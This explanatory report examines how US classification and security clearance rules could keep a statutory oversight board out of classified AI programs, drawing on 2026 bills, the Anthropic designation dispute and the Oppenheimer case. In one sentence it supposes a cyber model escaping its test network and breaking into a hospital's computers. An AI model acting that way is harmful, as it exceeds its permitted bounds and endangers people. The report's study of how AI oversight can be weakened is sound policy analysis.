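# Security Clearance Control and the Exclusion of Overseers from Classified AI Programs

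## What a clearance is and why an AI oversight board would need one

In the United States, the president controls which government information is classified and who may see it. Agency officials make nearly all of the individual decisions, using authority that comes from the president. This raises the question of whether a president could stop an independent board from overseeing a classified AI program without removing any of its members.

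Congress can make an official hard to fire. But an official whose job is to inspect a secret program also needs permission to see it, and that permission comes from the branch of government that runs the program. An overseer who loses that permission keeps the title, salary and vote but can no longer find out what the program is doing. This report uses "exclusion" to mean the loss of access to a program by an overseer who remains in office.

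The question matters most for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. A government that believed it was close to building AGI would have reasons to keep the work secret, some of them good, such as fear of theft by a rival state. That secrecy would make outside inspection harder just when mistakes could do the most harm.

### Levels, compartments and programs

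Congress has passed some laws on classified information, but presidents have set most of the rules by executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. These orders have typically covered who may classify information, who may read it and how it eventually becomes public. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets three levels of classification based on the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage.

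A classification level reflects how much damage a leak would do, not who needs to read the material, so the government adds further restrictions for the most sensitive work. Intelligence agencies divide information about their sources and methods into compartments, each with its own approved readers. This material is called sensitive compartmented information. The compartments restrict access within the existing levels, though people often describe them as a level above Top Secret. Someone approved for one compartment may not know that another exists.

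A special access program similarly restricts entry to a whole program. Its rules are stricter than its classification level requires, and it usually has a list of approved people. Someone who joins the list receives a briefing and signs a nondisclosure agreement specific to that program. Officials call that person "read in".

A clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a stated level. Revocation ends the clearance, and suspension stops access while a review is pending. Access to particular information also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, which is a decision that the person needs that information for a lawful government function.

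Whoever holds classified information decides whether another person needs to know it, and must also confirm that person's identity and clearance before sharing it. For an ordinary Secret memo, this may come down to a colleague's quick judgment. For a special access program, the people in charge of the program usually have a large say, so an office under inspection may help decide whether the inspector needs to see its information. Agencies can waive the need-to-know requirement for some readers. The IT Law Wiki lists former presidents and vice presidents, historical researchers, and former policy officials appointed by a president or vice president, but not sitting overseers.

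Official head counts measure eligibility for a clearance. *Eligibility for Federal Gov't Security Clearances Fell 6% in FY 2015* (Edwards, 2016) cites a figure from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. It shows that 4,249,053 government employees and contractors were eligible in fiscal year 2015, down 5.9 percent. Any given special access program would exclude nearly all of them, and a count by clearance level doesn't show how many people can enter a particular program. The total comes from a series that Congress ordered. According to ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2016 Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, the law requires the number of employees with a clearance at each level on October 1, along with similar data for contractors.

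Data on how long clearances take are poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined clearance data from seven agencies and found more than 60 percent of it unreliable. Of the processing-time figures GAO analyzed, 86 percent were inaccurate, mostly because of a calculation method that did not follow ODNI's guidance. A new board that planned its first year around the official averages could badly misjudge when its engineers would be able to start.

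### The model board

No AGI oversight board of the kind discussed here is known to exist, so this report tests the law against a hypothetical one, the model board. Congress creates it by statute. It has thirty staff and five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Three members make a quorum, the minimum the board needs to act. The members have for-cause protection, meaning the president may remove them only for reasons stated in the statute, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. The example assumes that the courts would enforce that protection.

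The board has two powers. It can inspect covered AI programs, including classified ones that the government runs itself. It also decides whether a program may start a large training run (the long computation that produces a model) or deploy a model.

The model board is deliberately strong. A president who disliked a weaker board could fire its members, and the clearance question would hardly come up. Because the president mostly can't remove this board's members, the example shows what control over classified information can do alone. If that control is enough to shut out the model board, it could probably shut out a board with less protection too.

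Suppose that an intelligence agency trains a large model for offensive cyber operations, classifies the work as Top Secret and runs it as a special access program. The board votes to inspect it. One member already has a Top Secret clearance and has signed the standard nondisclosure agreement, but she still cannot see the program's information. Someone with authority over the program has to accept that she needs the information for her job, and her name has to go on the access list. She then has to attend the briefing and sign the program's own agreement before she can open the test results. She may not be able to make much of them alone, because checking a training run means going through code, logs and records of computing use. The staff would do that work, and each engineer she wants beside her has to go through the same steps.

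The board could do much of its work without clearances. Private companies build most of the leading models, and their secrets are mostly commercial. A statute could give the board a right to see trade secrets without involving the clearance system. The board needs clearances when the government classifies what a developer is doing or does the work itself. It has no substitute for access in those cases, because it cannot rely on press reports or on outside researchers testing the product.

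### How near the bills of 2026 come

In early December 2026, three proposals for overseeing frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, were before Congress or circulating there, but none was law. They would replace or add to a thin, voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409, in which the White House reviews new models before release. In an August letter, five Democratic senators complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's office announced the letter in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

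All three proposals would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models, and would give the government the power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Unlike the model board, this regulator would be inside a cabinet department and work under a secretary, who works under the president.

The first version of the FRONTIER Act shows the difference most plainly. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives gives the power to write regulations to a single Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.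 A clause in the bill's list of definitions has the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary and includes no provision for Senate confirmation or grounds for removal. A post on the forum LessWrong makes the complaint in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. A president unhappy with the Under Secretary would have little use for the clearance system, since the Secretary could appoint someone else.

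The July bill assigns inspection to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the bill requires developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to retain such an organization and give it unredacted materials and records at any time. On paper, this right is as broad as the model board's right to inspect, but it applies only to companies. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and the bill covers only models that someone makes available or uses in interstate or foreign commerce. An agency that trained a model for its own classified use would seem to have a decent argument that both provisions put it outside the bill.

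The July version would also complicate creating a board with the power to halt training runs. It lets the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a final one, renewable only on a new finding. It also makes those orders the only way any federal actor may restrict a model because of such a risk. If Congress had passed that text and then created such a board, the board's statute would have needed an exception to the earlier law.

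Trahan has since revised the bill. Targeted News Service carried a release on November 19 in which her office summarized the new version and promised the full text later. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards and that Obernolte has not formally signed on. The revision also leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have barred new state rules on the same matters.

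Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3 according to Targeted News Service, comes closer to the model board's power over deployments. It would create a licensing regime that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organizations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act goes further but is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on November 19 that included civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The Commerce Department's Center for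 AI Standards and Innovation could require developers to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into building a model. Among the three proposals, this provision comes closest to a power to rule on training runs. Hashim and colleagues see delay as the draft's biggest problem, because the emergency power would take effect almost at once but most other provisions would not do so for 18 months.

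Together, the three proposals before Congress contain something like the powers of the model board. They appear to lack its independence, since Hashim and colleagues describe no multi-member body and no protection against removal in any of them.

Trahan's section-by-section summary of the July FRONTIER Act doesn't mention clearances for regulators or evaluators, and neither does Jacobs's release on the SAFE AI Act. The closest provision in the July text requires rules for handling "sensitive information" and protecting trade secrets, which is a different problem. These omissions are weak evidence, since a bill could contain a clause on clearances that a summary or press release leaves out. But without such a clause, government evaluators and the staff of private verification organizations would have to go through the ordinary process to see a company's classified work. An agency would have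 to clear them, and someone in charge of the work would have to agree that they needed to see it.

The 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and could then add what they left out.

### Three decisions that can exclude an overseer

Any of three separate decisions can keep an overseer out of a classified program, and none of them involves firing anyone. Different officials may make them at different times. People tend to speak as if "pulling someone's clearance" were the only way, perhaps because the best-known Supreme Court case in the area, *Navy v. Egan* (1988), was about a clearance.

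1. Classifying the program: an official with the authority to classify puts the program's information at a level, or behind special access rules, that the overseer does not yet have approval to pass.
2. Withdrawing the clearance: an agency revokes or suspends the overseer's eligibility, which cuts off classified information in general and not just one program.
3. Denying need-to-know: the people who control the program decide that an overseer with a valid clearance does not require its information, and do not read that overseer in.

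## How an AI program becomes classified, and who can see inside one now

Clearances and need-to-know matter only once someone has classified a program. Executive Order 13526 controls who may do that and on what grounds. An agency's own AI project would easily meet the order's conditions, but a private laboratory's own research mostly does not meet them.

### The conditions for classifying

In the text that the White House published, an official may classify information only when all of these are true:

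- The official has original classification authority, the power to classify something for the first time.
- The government owns, controls or produced the information, or someone else produced it for the government.
- The information fits one of eight subject headings.
- The official judges that a leak could reasonably be expected to do at least Confidential-level damage.

The president and vice president have this authority, and so do agency heads and other officials whom the president designates. They can delegate it in writing to a named person or post. An engineer who marks a test report Secret usually doesn't have it and instead follows a classification guide, which lists the facts about a subject that are classified, at what level and for how long. The official who runs a program can also approve its guide, as long as he has the authority to classify at the highest level the guide uses.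 That official could decide in advance that every evaluation of a model is Top Secret, if he judged that a leak would do enough harm to justify that level.

Several of the eight headings would cover AI, although it has no heading of its own. They include weapons systems and military operations, intelligence activities and cryptology, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Another covers the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and projects relating to national security, which are roughly what an AI safety test measures.

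To meet the damage requirement, the official must be able to describe the harm, but the reason marked on the document need only cite the subject heading. An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information must not classify it, though under the order this rule creates no rights that a court could enforce. Secrecy must also end, by default after ten years and in most cases after no more than 25, but these limits are little help to a board that has to rule on a training run next month.

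Presidents can rewrite these rules, and the 2009 order, Executive Order 13526, revoked an earlier one. President Trump had not replaced the 2009 order by August 2026. That month Michael Thomas, who directs the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the classification system, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that Executive Order 13526 defines the classification rules, and he mentioned no amendment. A separate Trump order on data sharing gave agencies 45 days to report on whether their policies led them to classify too much, according to ExecutiveGov's *EO Grants Federal Officials Full Access to Unclassified Agency Data*. That order did not change the conditions for classifying information.

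### Applying the rules to an AI project

The table applies the order to five kinds of information that the model board would want. The order has no provision written for AI, so the matches are interpretations of its text.

| Information | Likely subject heading | Possible obstacle to classifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Weapons systems, intelligence activities or technology, depending on the model's use | Ownership, if a company trained the model for its own customers |
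| Training methods | Technology relating to national security | A ban on classifying basic research with no clear link to national security |
| Evaluation results | Capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems | Little, if the government ran or ordered the tests |
| Incident reports | Vulnerabilities of systems | A ban on classifying to hide lawbreaking or error |
| The project's existence | Military plans or intelligence activities | Public traces such as hiring and power contracts |

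Incident reports are the hardest case. Suppose the cyber model in the earlier example escaped its test network and broke into a hospital's computers. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment, but this ban concerns the official's purpose. A useful report would explain how the model escaped, which would reveal a vulnerability that a hostile state could exploit. An official who classified the report for that reason would comply with the order, even if he was also glad to keep the incident secret.

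Officials who break the ban risk a reprimand, suspension or dismissal, but someone first has to see the document and work out why they classified it. The order encourages "authorized holders" (people who qualify for access to the information) to challenge classifications they think are improper, and it protects them from retribution. A board member who has not been given access to the program could not use this procedure.

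She could still ask for a declassification review, as any member of the public can. Appeals go to an interagency panel whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals pending in August 2026, and ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines for answering.

The project's existence can be secret even when outsiders could piece it together. Officials may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that the separate facts do not and that meets the order's standards. A chip purchase, a data center lease and a group of new hires might each be public while a memo connecting them was classified Secret, so the board might not know there was anything to ask for.

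### Government projects, contractors and private laboratories

Ownership is no obstacle to classifying the weights, logs and test results of a project that an agency runs itself, because the government produces them. The same is true of work that a company does for an agency under contract. If a contractor without classification authority produces information that seems to need classifying, the contractor must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide.

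When an agency rents a commercial model, the ordinary weights remain the company's property and stay unclassified, because the company trained the model for the general market. The agency's questions, the model's answers and any version retrained on secret data would be government information. An overseer with a right to inspect companies could therefore examine the ordinary model without a clearance and still learn nothing about how the military uses it.

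Research that a laboratory does for itself, with its own money, falls outside the order, however dangerous the results. The government can bring the work under the order by contracting for it or otherwise taking control of it. If a laboratory merely reports a discovery, officials can classify their own analysis of it, but the laboratory's notes should stay unclassified as long as the government neither owns nor controls them.

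A different rule applies to nuclear weapons data. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in 1946 and kept it in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of materials such as plutonium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except data the government has removed from it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to decide that a new fact is secret. The Act also has no ownership test. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home would hold Restricted Data from that moment.

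The government relied on that reading in 1979, when it won an injunction against an article about the hydrogen bomb in the magazine *The Progressive*. After others published similar material, it dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, so the constitutional question remained unresolved. Executive Order 13526 does not govern Restricted Data, which remains under the Act.

Congress has passed no such law for AI. A private laboratory's weights start out unclassified, so an ordinary statute could let the model board inspect them. If Congress made advanced weights secret from their creation, the board would need the executive's permission for every serious inspection of a private company as well.

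### Creating a special access program

Only more senior officials can place a program under special access rules. Unless the president authorizes someone else, this must be done by the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, the secretary of defense, energy, homeland security or state, or the principal deputy of any of these officials. The director of national intelligence makes the decision for programs about intelligence sources, methods and activities, except military operational, strategic and tactical programs.

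Either a statute must require the program, or the official must make a specific finding that particular information faces an exceptional threat or is exceptionally vulnerable, and that the normal rules for its classification level would not protect it. Model weights seem to suit this finding well, because a spy who copied the file containing them once would have the whole product of a training run that may have been very expensive.

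The order requires officials to keep the number of these programs to "an absolute minimum" and requires the head of the agency that runs each program, or that person's deputy, to review it every year. A separate statute governs notice to Congress about the Pentagon's programs.

The order does give one inspector from outside the agency, ISOO's director, a right of access to special access programs to check that they follow the classification rules. But an agency head may limit that access to the director and one colleague or, for extraordinarily sensitive programs, to the director alone. If the model board had the same terms, one person would have to review the code and logs of a large training run without help from the board's thirty staff.

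When ISOO makes an on-site review, an agency head who thinks that access to some category of information would pose an exceptional risk has 60 days to recommend that the president refuse it. Under the White House text, the inspectors have no access while the president considers the request, and the president has no deadline to answer. ISOO, the executive branch's own inspector, could therefore lose access without anyone revoking a clearance.

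### Companies on military networks

The military was using commercial AI models well before the disputes of 2026. The Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to an order from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* that Anthropic was the first AI company on the classified network.

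OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to supply models for classified use by the department, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. To enforce those limits, the company relied on the contract, on running the models only in the cloud with its own safety software, and on its own cleared staff. Its engineers would work alongside the government, with safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

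Those researchers are probably the closest existing counterpart to the model board's staff, because they come from outside the government, work on safety and have some view of classified use. When asked whether the deal could allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, OpenAI cited them as "additional assurance". But the government grants their clearances and can withdraw them. OpenAI's account mentions no promise to keep any researcher cleared, to replace one who loses access or to tell the company why. It also doesn't explain which records the researchers may see or whom they may warn.

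The company has some protection that doesn't depend on a particular person's clearance. It controls the safety software, including classifiers, which are automated filters that flag forbidden uses. It says this lets it verify independently that the department respects the limits. It could also end the contract after a violation. The filters would keep running if every researcher lost access, but someone would presumably still need a clearance to investigate an alert about a classified operation. The company can cancel because it is a supplier, and the model board would have nothing to withhold from an agency that trained its own model.

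The agreement also leaves out the agencies most likely to run a program like the one in the worked example. OpenAI said in a March 2 update that the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

### The exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that buying from the company posed a supply-chain risk to national security. The department canceled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out in court that the department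 had also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the decision reasonable given the company's refusal and rejected its claim of retaliation. In his opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the wider government ban. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in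 November.

The Pentagon did this through procurement law, without needing to revoke anyone's clearance. Once the contracts ended, employees with valid clearances would have had no classified deployment left to watch. The ruling is a limited precedent for the model board because Anthropic was a vendor, and Congress had given the secretary a specific power over vendors. A board created by statute would not depend on a contract. Still, two judges accepted a supplier's safety limits as a reason to exclude it, and any company that hopes to act as a check on classified AI must take that into account.

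The government has also restricted access to AI models without classifying them. Froman's *Myths Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes how it invoked export controls in June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's most powerful models. A security clearance would have made no difference, since the restriction was based on citizenship.

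### Government evaluators and the NSA's request

Government evaluators see more of AI companies' unreleased models than almost anyone else outside the companies. Trump's June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity requires federal agencies to expand their oversight of advanced systems, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order encourages developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

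The NSA's part in this may be larger than the public order suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He names no source for these claims and doesn't identify the models, so it is hard to tell how often the administration has rejected or pulled one back.

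These evaluators come from outside the companies but work within the executive branch. NSA staff need clearances for classified work, as do evaluators at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation when a test involves classified information. Their superiors can take them off a project even if their clearances remain valid. If the reasons for holding back a model were classified, the model board would need access to learn them.

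The NSA's dealings with the laboratories over cryptography raise the ownership question. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the findings to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Two days earlier, *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA had asked both companies to halt such research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the *Times* report.

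A Reuters article, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), then reported that Google had paused too. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. VandeHei was less sure that all three had complied.

The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold a government clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. It also wanted to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for company employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

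Executive Order 13526 would not easily support such a rule by itself. Cryptology is on its list of classifiable subjects, and an official could readily describe the damage from a broken cipher. But the laboratories did this research for themselves. The results of a small team working closely with the NSA might qualify if a contract meant they were "produced for" the government, or if the agency took control of them. Coordination alone probably would not be enough. None of these reports describes the NSA as having already classified the companies' findings.

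VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees what in this field. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the same research.

A clearance rule would make part of a private laboratory's work harder for the model board to inspect. The board could have inspected cryptography tests under an ordinary statute in the summer of 2026, but under the rule, its engineers might need clearances to read the same results. The laboratory's researchers would also need the executive's permission, and some might not get it. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and then forbid them to read it.

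## How a clearance is granted, suspended and revoked

Because a clearance decision concerns one person, it is a more obvious way to keep out a particular overseer than classifying a program, which affects everyone who might want to look inside it. Two executive orders set most of the procedure. *Executive Order 12968* (1995) sets the standard for eligibility and gives government employees a way to appeal. *Executive Order 10865* (1960) gives contractors' employees a separate right to a hearing.

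Suppose the model board hires an engineer from a commercial AI laboratory to read training logs, and she needs a Top Secret clearance.

### From sponsorship to a decision

People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. An agency has to sponsor them, and Executive Order 12968 allows this only if the agency can show a foreseeable need for access. The order also requires agencies to keep the number of eligible people to the minimum their work demands. No one becomes eligible merely through a "title, rank, position, or affiliation", so even a board member confirmed by the Senate would need a favorable eligibility decision, just as an engineer would.

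The engineer fills in a long questionnaire about where she has lived, whom she knows abroad, what she owes and whether she has used drugs. She consents to let investigators see certain financial, credit and foreign travel records while she has access and for three years afterward. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a Pentagon agency that does most of the government's background investigations, then checks records and interviews people who know her. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph and a psychological or medical exam, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process*.

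A trained official called an adjudicator decides whether giving her access is "clearly consistent" with national security, and must resolve any doubt against her. Since 2017 adjudicators have used the thirteen guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the director of national intelligence issued. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can ease it. For example, an old debt may count for little if she is paying it off. The adjudicator is supposed to consider the person as a whole.

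Foreign influence could be a common problem for AI staff, since many researchers in the field grew up abroad or have family there. Someone who is not a U.S. citizen can't get an ordinary clearance, but an agency with compelling reasons may give a foreign expert limited access to a specific project. The board could therefore lose some of its best candidates even if no one acts in bad faith.

None of the guidelines lists opposition to a government policy as a concern. But the personal conduct guideline covers questionable judgment and unwillingness to follow rules, which gives an adjudicator considerable discretion.

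### Current processing times

ClearanceJobs, a site for people who hold or want clearances, reports that a contractor's employee now waits 243 days on average for a first Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the adjudication 126. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days.

Government-wide figures are lower. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the interagency group in charge of reforming the process, gives an average of 148 days for Top Secret cases in January to March 2026, down from 205 a quarter earlier. The target is 75. These averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, under a method Congress set in 2004. The council has begun counting every case in its figures for investigations, which raised the April–June average for Top Secret investigations from 67 days to 82. GAO's audit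 found that a third of the official timing figures were wrong by 20 percent or more.

According to the intelligence agencies' recruitment site, applicants should expect a wait of nine to twelve months, and an existing clearance may not shorten it. This estimate is more relevant if an intelligence agency handles the board's clearances.

Workers can start sooner on a preliminary decision. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent do, though only about half of agencies supplied data for the previous quarter. For high-risk positions, that decision took 24 days on average. The board could also hire people who already have clearances, which the Pentagon can transfer between its own offices in about two days. With either route, a special access program could still refuse entry.

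A president can let staff skip the wait. On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, Trump gave immediate interim Top Secret clearances, valid for up to six months, to White House staff whose names his counsel supplied. An office that the president favors could start work at once, while the model board might spend most of its first year waiting for clearances.

### Who decides for an independent board

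Under Executive Order 12968, agency heads and the officials they designate decide who is eligible for access to classified information. The order's definition of an agency seems broad enough to include an independent board in the executive branch, so the model board's chair might have the authority to clear the board's own staff. In practice, a body of thirty people has no investigators and probably no adjudicators, so it would usually depend on a larger agency for both.

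The director of national intelligence sets clearance policy for the whole government and, under Executive Order 13467, has final authority over which agencies may decide eligibility. In the worked example, the program under inspection belongs to an intelligence agency. The director, who oversees the intelligence agencies, would therefore have the power to choose the office that clears the inspectors.

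The board's five members are in a slightly different position because the FBI customarily investigates a president's nominees, and the White House sees the results before it sends a name to the Senate. A president who wanted to keep someone off the board would do it then. The problem for a sitting member arises if the president has a change of mind or a new president takes office.

Once one agency has found a person eligible, the others must accept the finding unless they have substantial information against it. This rule would give the board some protection against an agency that wanted to repeat the investigation. But the head of the agency that created a special access program sets the procedure for entering it. If the program concerns intelligence activities, the director of national intelligence sets the procedure instead. In exceptional circumstances, either official may add their own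 checks.

### Continuous vetting and suspension

Agencies used to reinvestigate people with clearances every several years. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering those reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, because continuous vetting had replaced them. Under continuous vetting, computers check records for events such as arrests and alert security staff. DCSA's backlog of alerts that need an investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

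An agency can suspend access while it looks into a concern, and the two executive orders offer little protection against this. The review procedures in Executive Order 12968 apply to denials and revocations, and Executive Order 10865 requires a hearing only before an agency "finally" denies or revokes access. Neither order requires an agency to give reasons before suspending access or limits how long a suspension can last. If the board had two months to rule on a training run, an unresolved question about a member's finances could keep her from seeing the evidence throughout, even if the agency eventually resolved it in her favor.

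### Statement of reasons, reply and appeal

An agency that finds an employee ineligible must give her a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits. In 1994, Congress ordered standards that let executive branch employees learn the reasons and respond before the agency takes final action (*50 USC 435*, since renumbered as section 3161).

The engineer may hire a lawyer, ask for the documents behind the decision and reply in writing. At some point, she may also appear in person before someone other than the investigators. If she still loses, she can appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. But the agency head appoints the panel and may decide the appeal personally after hearing its recommendation.

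A contractor's employee gets a process closer to a trial. He replies under oath, appears in person with a lawyer and can cross-examine people who have made statements against him. The final notice must state whether he won or lost on each allegation. Cross-examination isn't required for confidential informants and some other witnesses who can't testify, but if the government uses their statements without it, only the department head can make the final decision against him, after personally reviewing the case.

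The difference goes back to William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his clearance and his job in the 1950s because of statements by people he was not allowed to question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorized this procedure. President Eisenhower issued Executive Order 10865 eight months later. As a result, the model board's engineer could get a better hearing as an employee of the board's contractor than as an employee of the board.

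### Clauses that cut the process short

Agency heads can avoid much of this procedure, and Executive Order 12968 gives them several ways to do it:

- Under section 5.1, a decision that an employee doesn't need access is discretionary and "conclusive". The agency need not find anything wrong with her, so the reply and appeal don't apply.
- Under section 5.2(d), the agency head or principal deputy can certify that a particular step would damage national security by revealing classified information. The agency then withholds that step.
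- Under section 5.2(e), the agency head can deny or end access without the usual procedures after determining that using them would be inconsistent with national security. That determination is also conclusive.

Section 9 of Executive Order 10865 gives department heads a similar override for contractors, which they must use personally. The 1994 statute also preserves agency heads' power to cut off access under other laws and orders. An employee who thinks her agency has misused these clauses can't rely on Executive Order 12968 in court because, under its last section, the order creates no enforceable right.

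The first clause concerns an employee's need for a level of classified information, which her own agency would presumably judge. It looks the easiest to use against an overseer because it doesn't require an accusation, but a board that ran its own security office could keep certifying that its engineers needed Top Secret access. If the board relied on another agency's security office, it might have to argue the point with that agency.

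### The Oppenheimer case

The government used a full hearing against J. Robert Oppenheimer, its most famous scientific adviser, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. From 1947 to 1952 he chaired the General Advisory Committee, which Congress had created to advise the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. By late 1953 he had left the committee and was only a consultant to the commission, on a contract due to end on June 30, 1954.

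In December 1953 President Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. The commission suspended his clearance and sent him a letter of charges. Most concerned his ties to communists in the 1930s and 1940s, including the false account he gave security officers of how a friend had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. But the letter also charged that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, even after President Truman decided to go ahead with it.

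A three-member board heard J. Robert Oppenheimer's case for nearly four weeks in April and May 1954. Much of the testimony concerned his advice about weapons. The FBI had been listening to his conversations with his lawyers and passing on what it learned to the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission's lawyer could also use secret files that Oppenheimer's lawyers, who had no clearances, were not allowed to see. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On June 29, a day before his contract expired, the commission agreed by four votes to one. The majority cited his associations and defects in his character, and denied that it was punishing him for his opinion of the hydrogen bomb.

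On December 16, 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the commission's decision against him. Her department had inherited the commission's records and powers. She found that the commission had used a flawed process that broke its own rules, but she did not hold a new hearing on the evidence.

The suspension of Oppenheimer's clearance cut him off for the last six months of his contract, whereas the final vote took away one more day. The Atomic Energy Commission could have stopped asking for his advice and let the contract lapse, because he was then an adviser and not a member of a statutory board. He had no fixed term, no vote and no right to inspect anything. The case is therefore better evidence about hearings than about the exclusion of statutory overseers. Oppenheimer had lawyers, witnesses and a written record, and his judges still spent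 days on whether he had given the right advice.

### Revocation by order of the president

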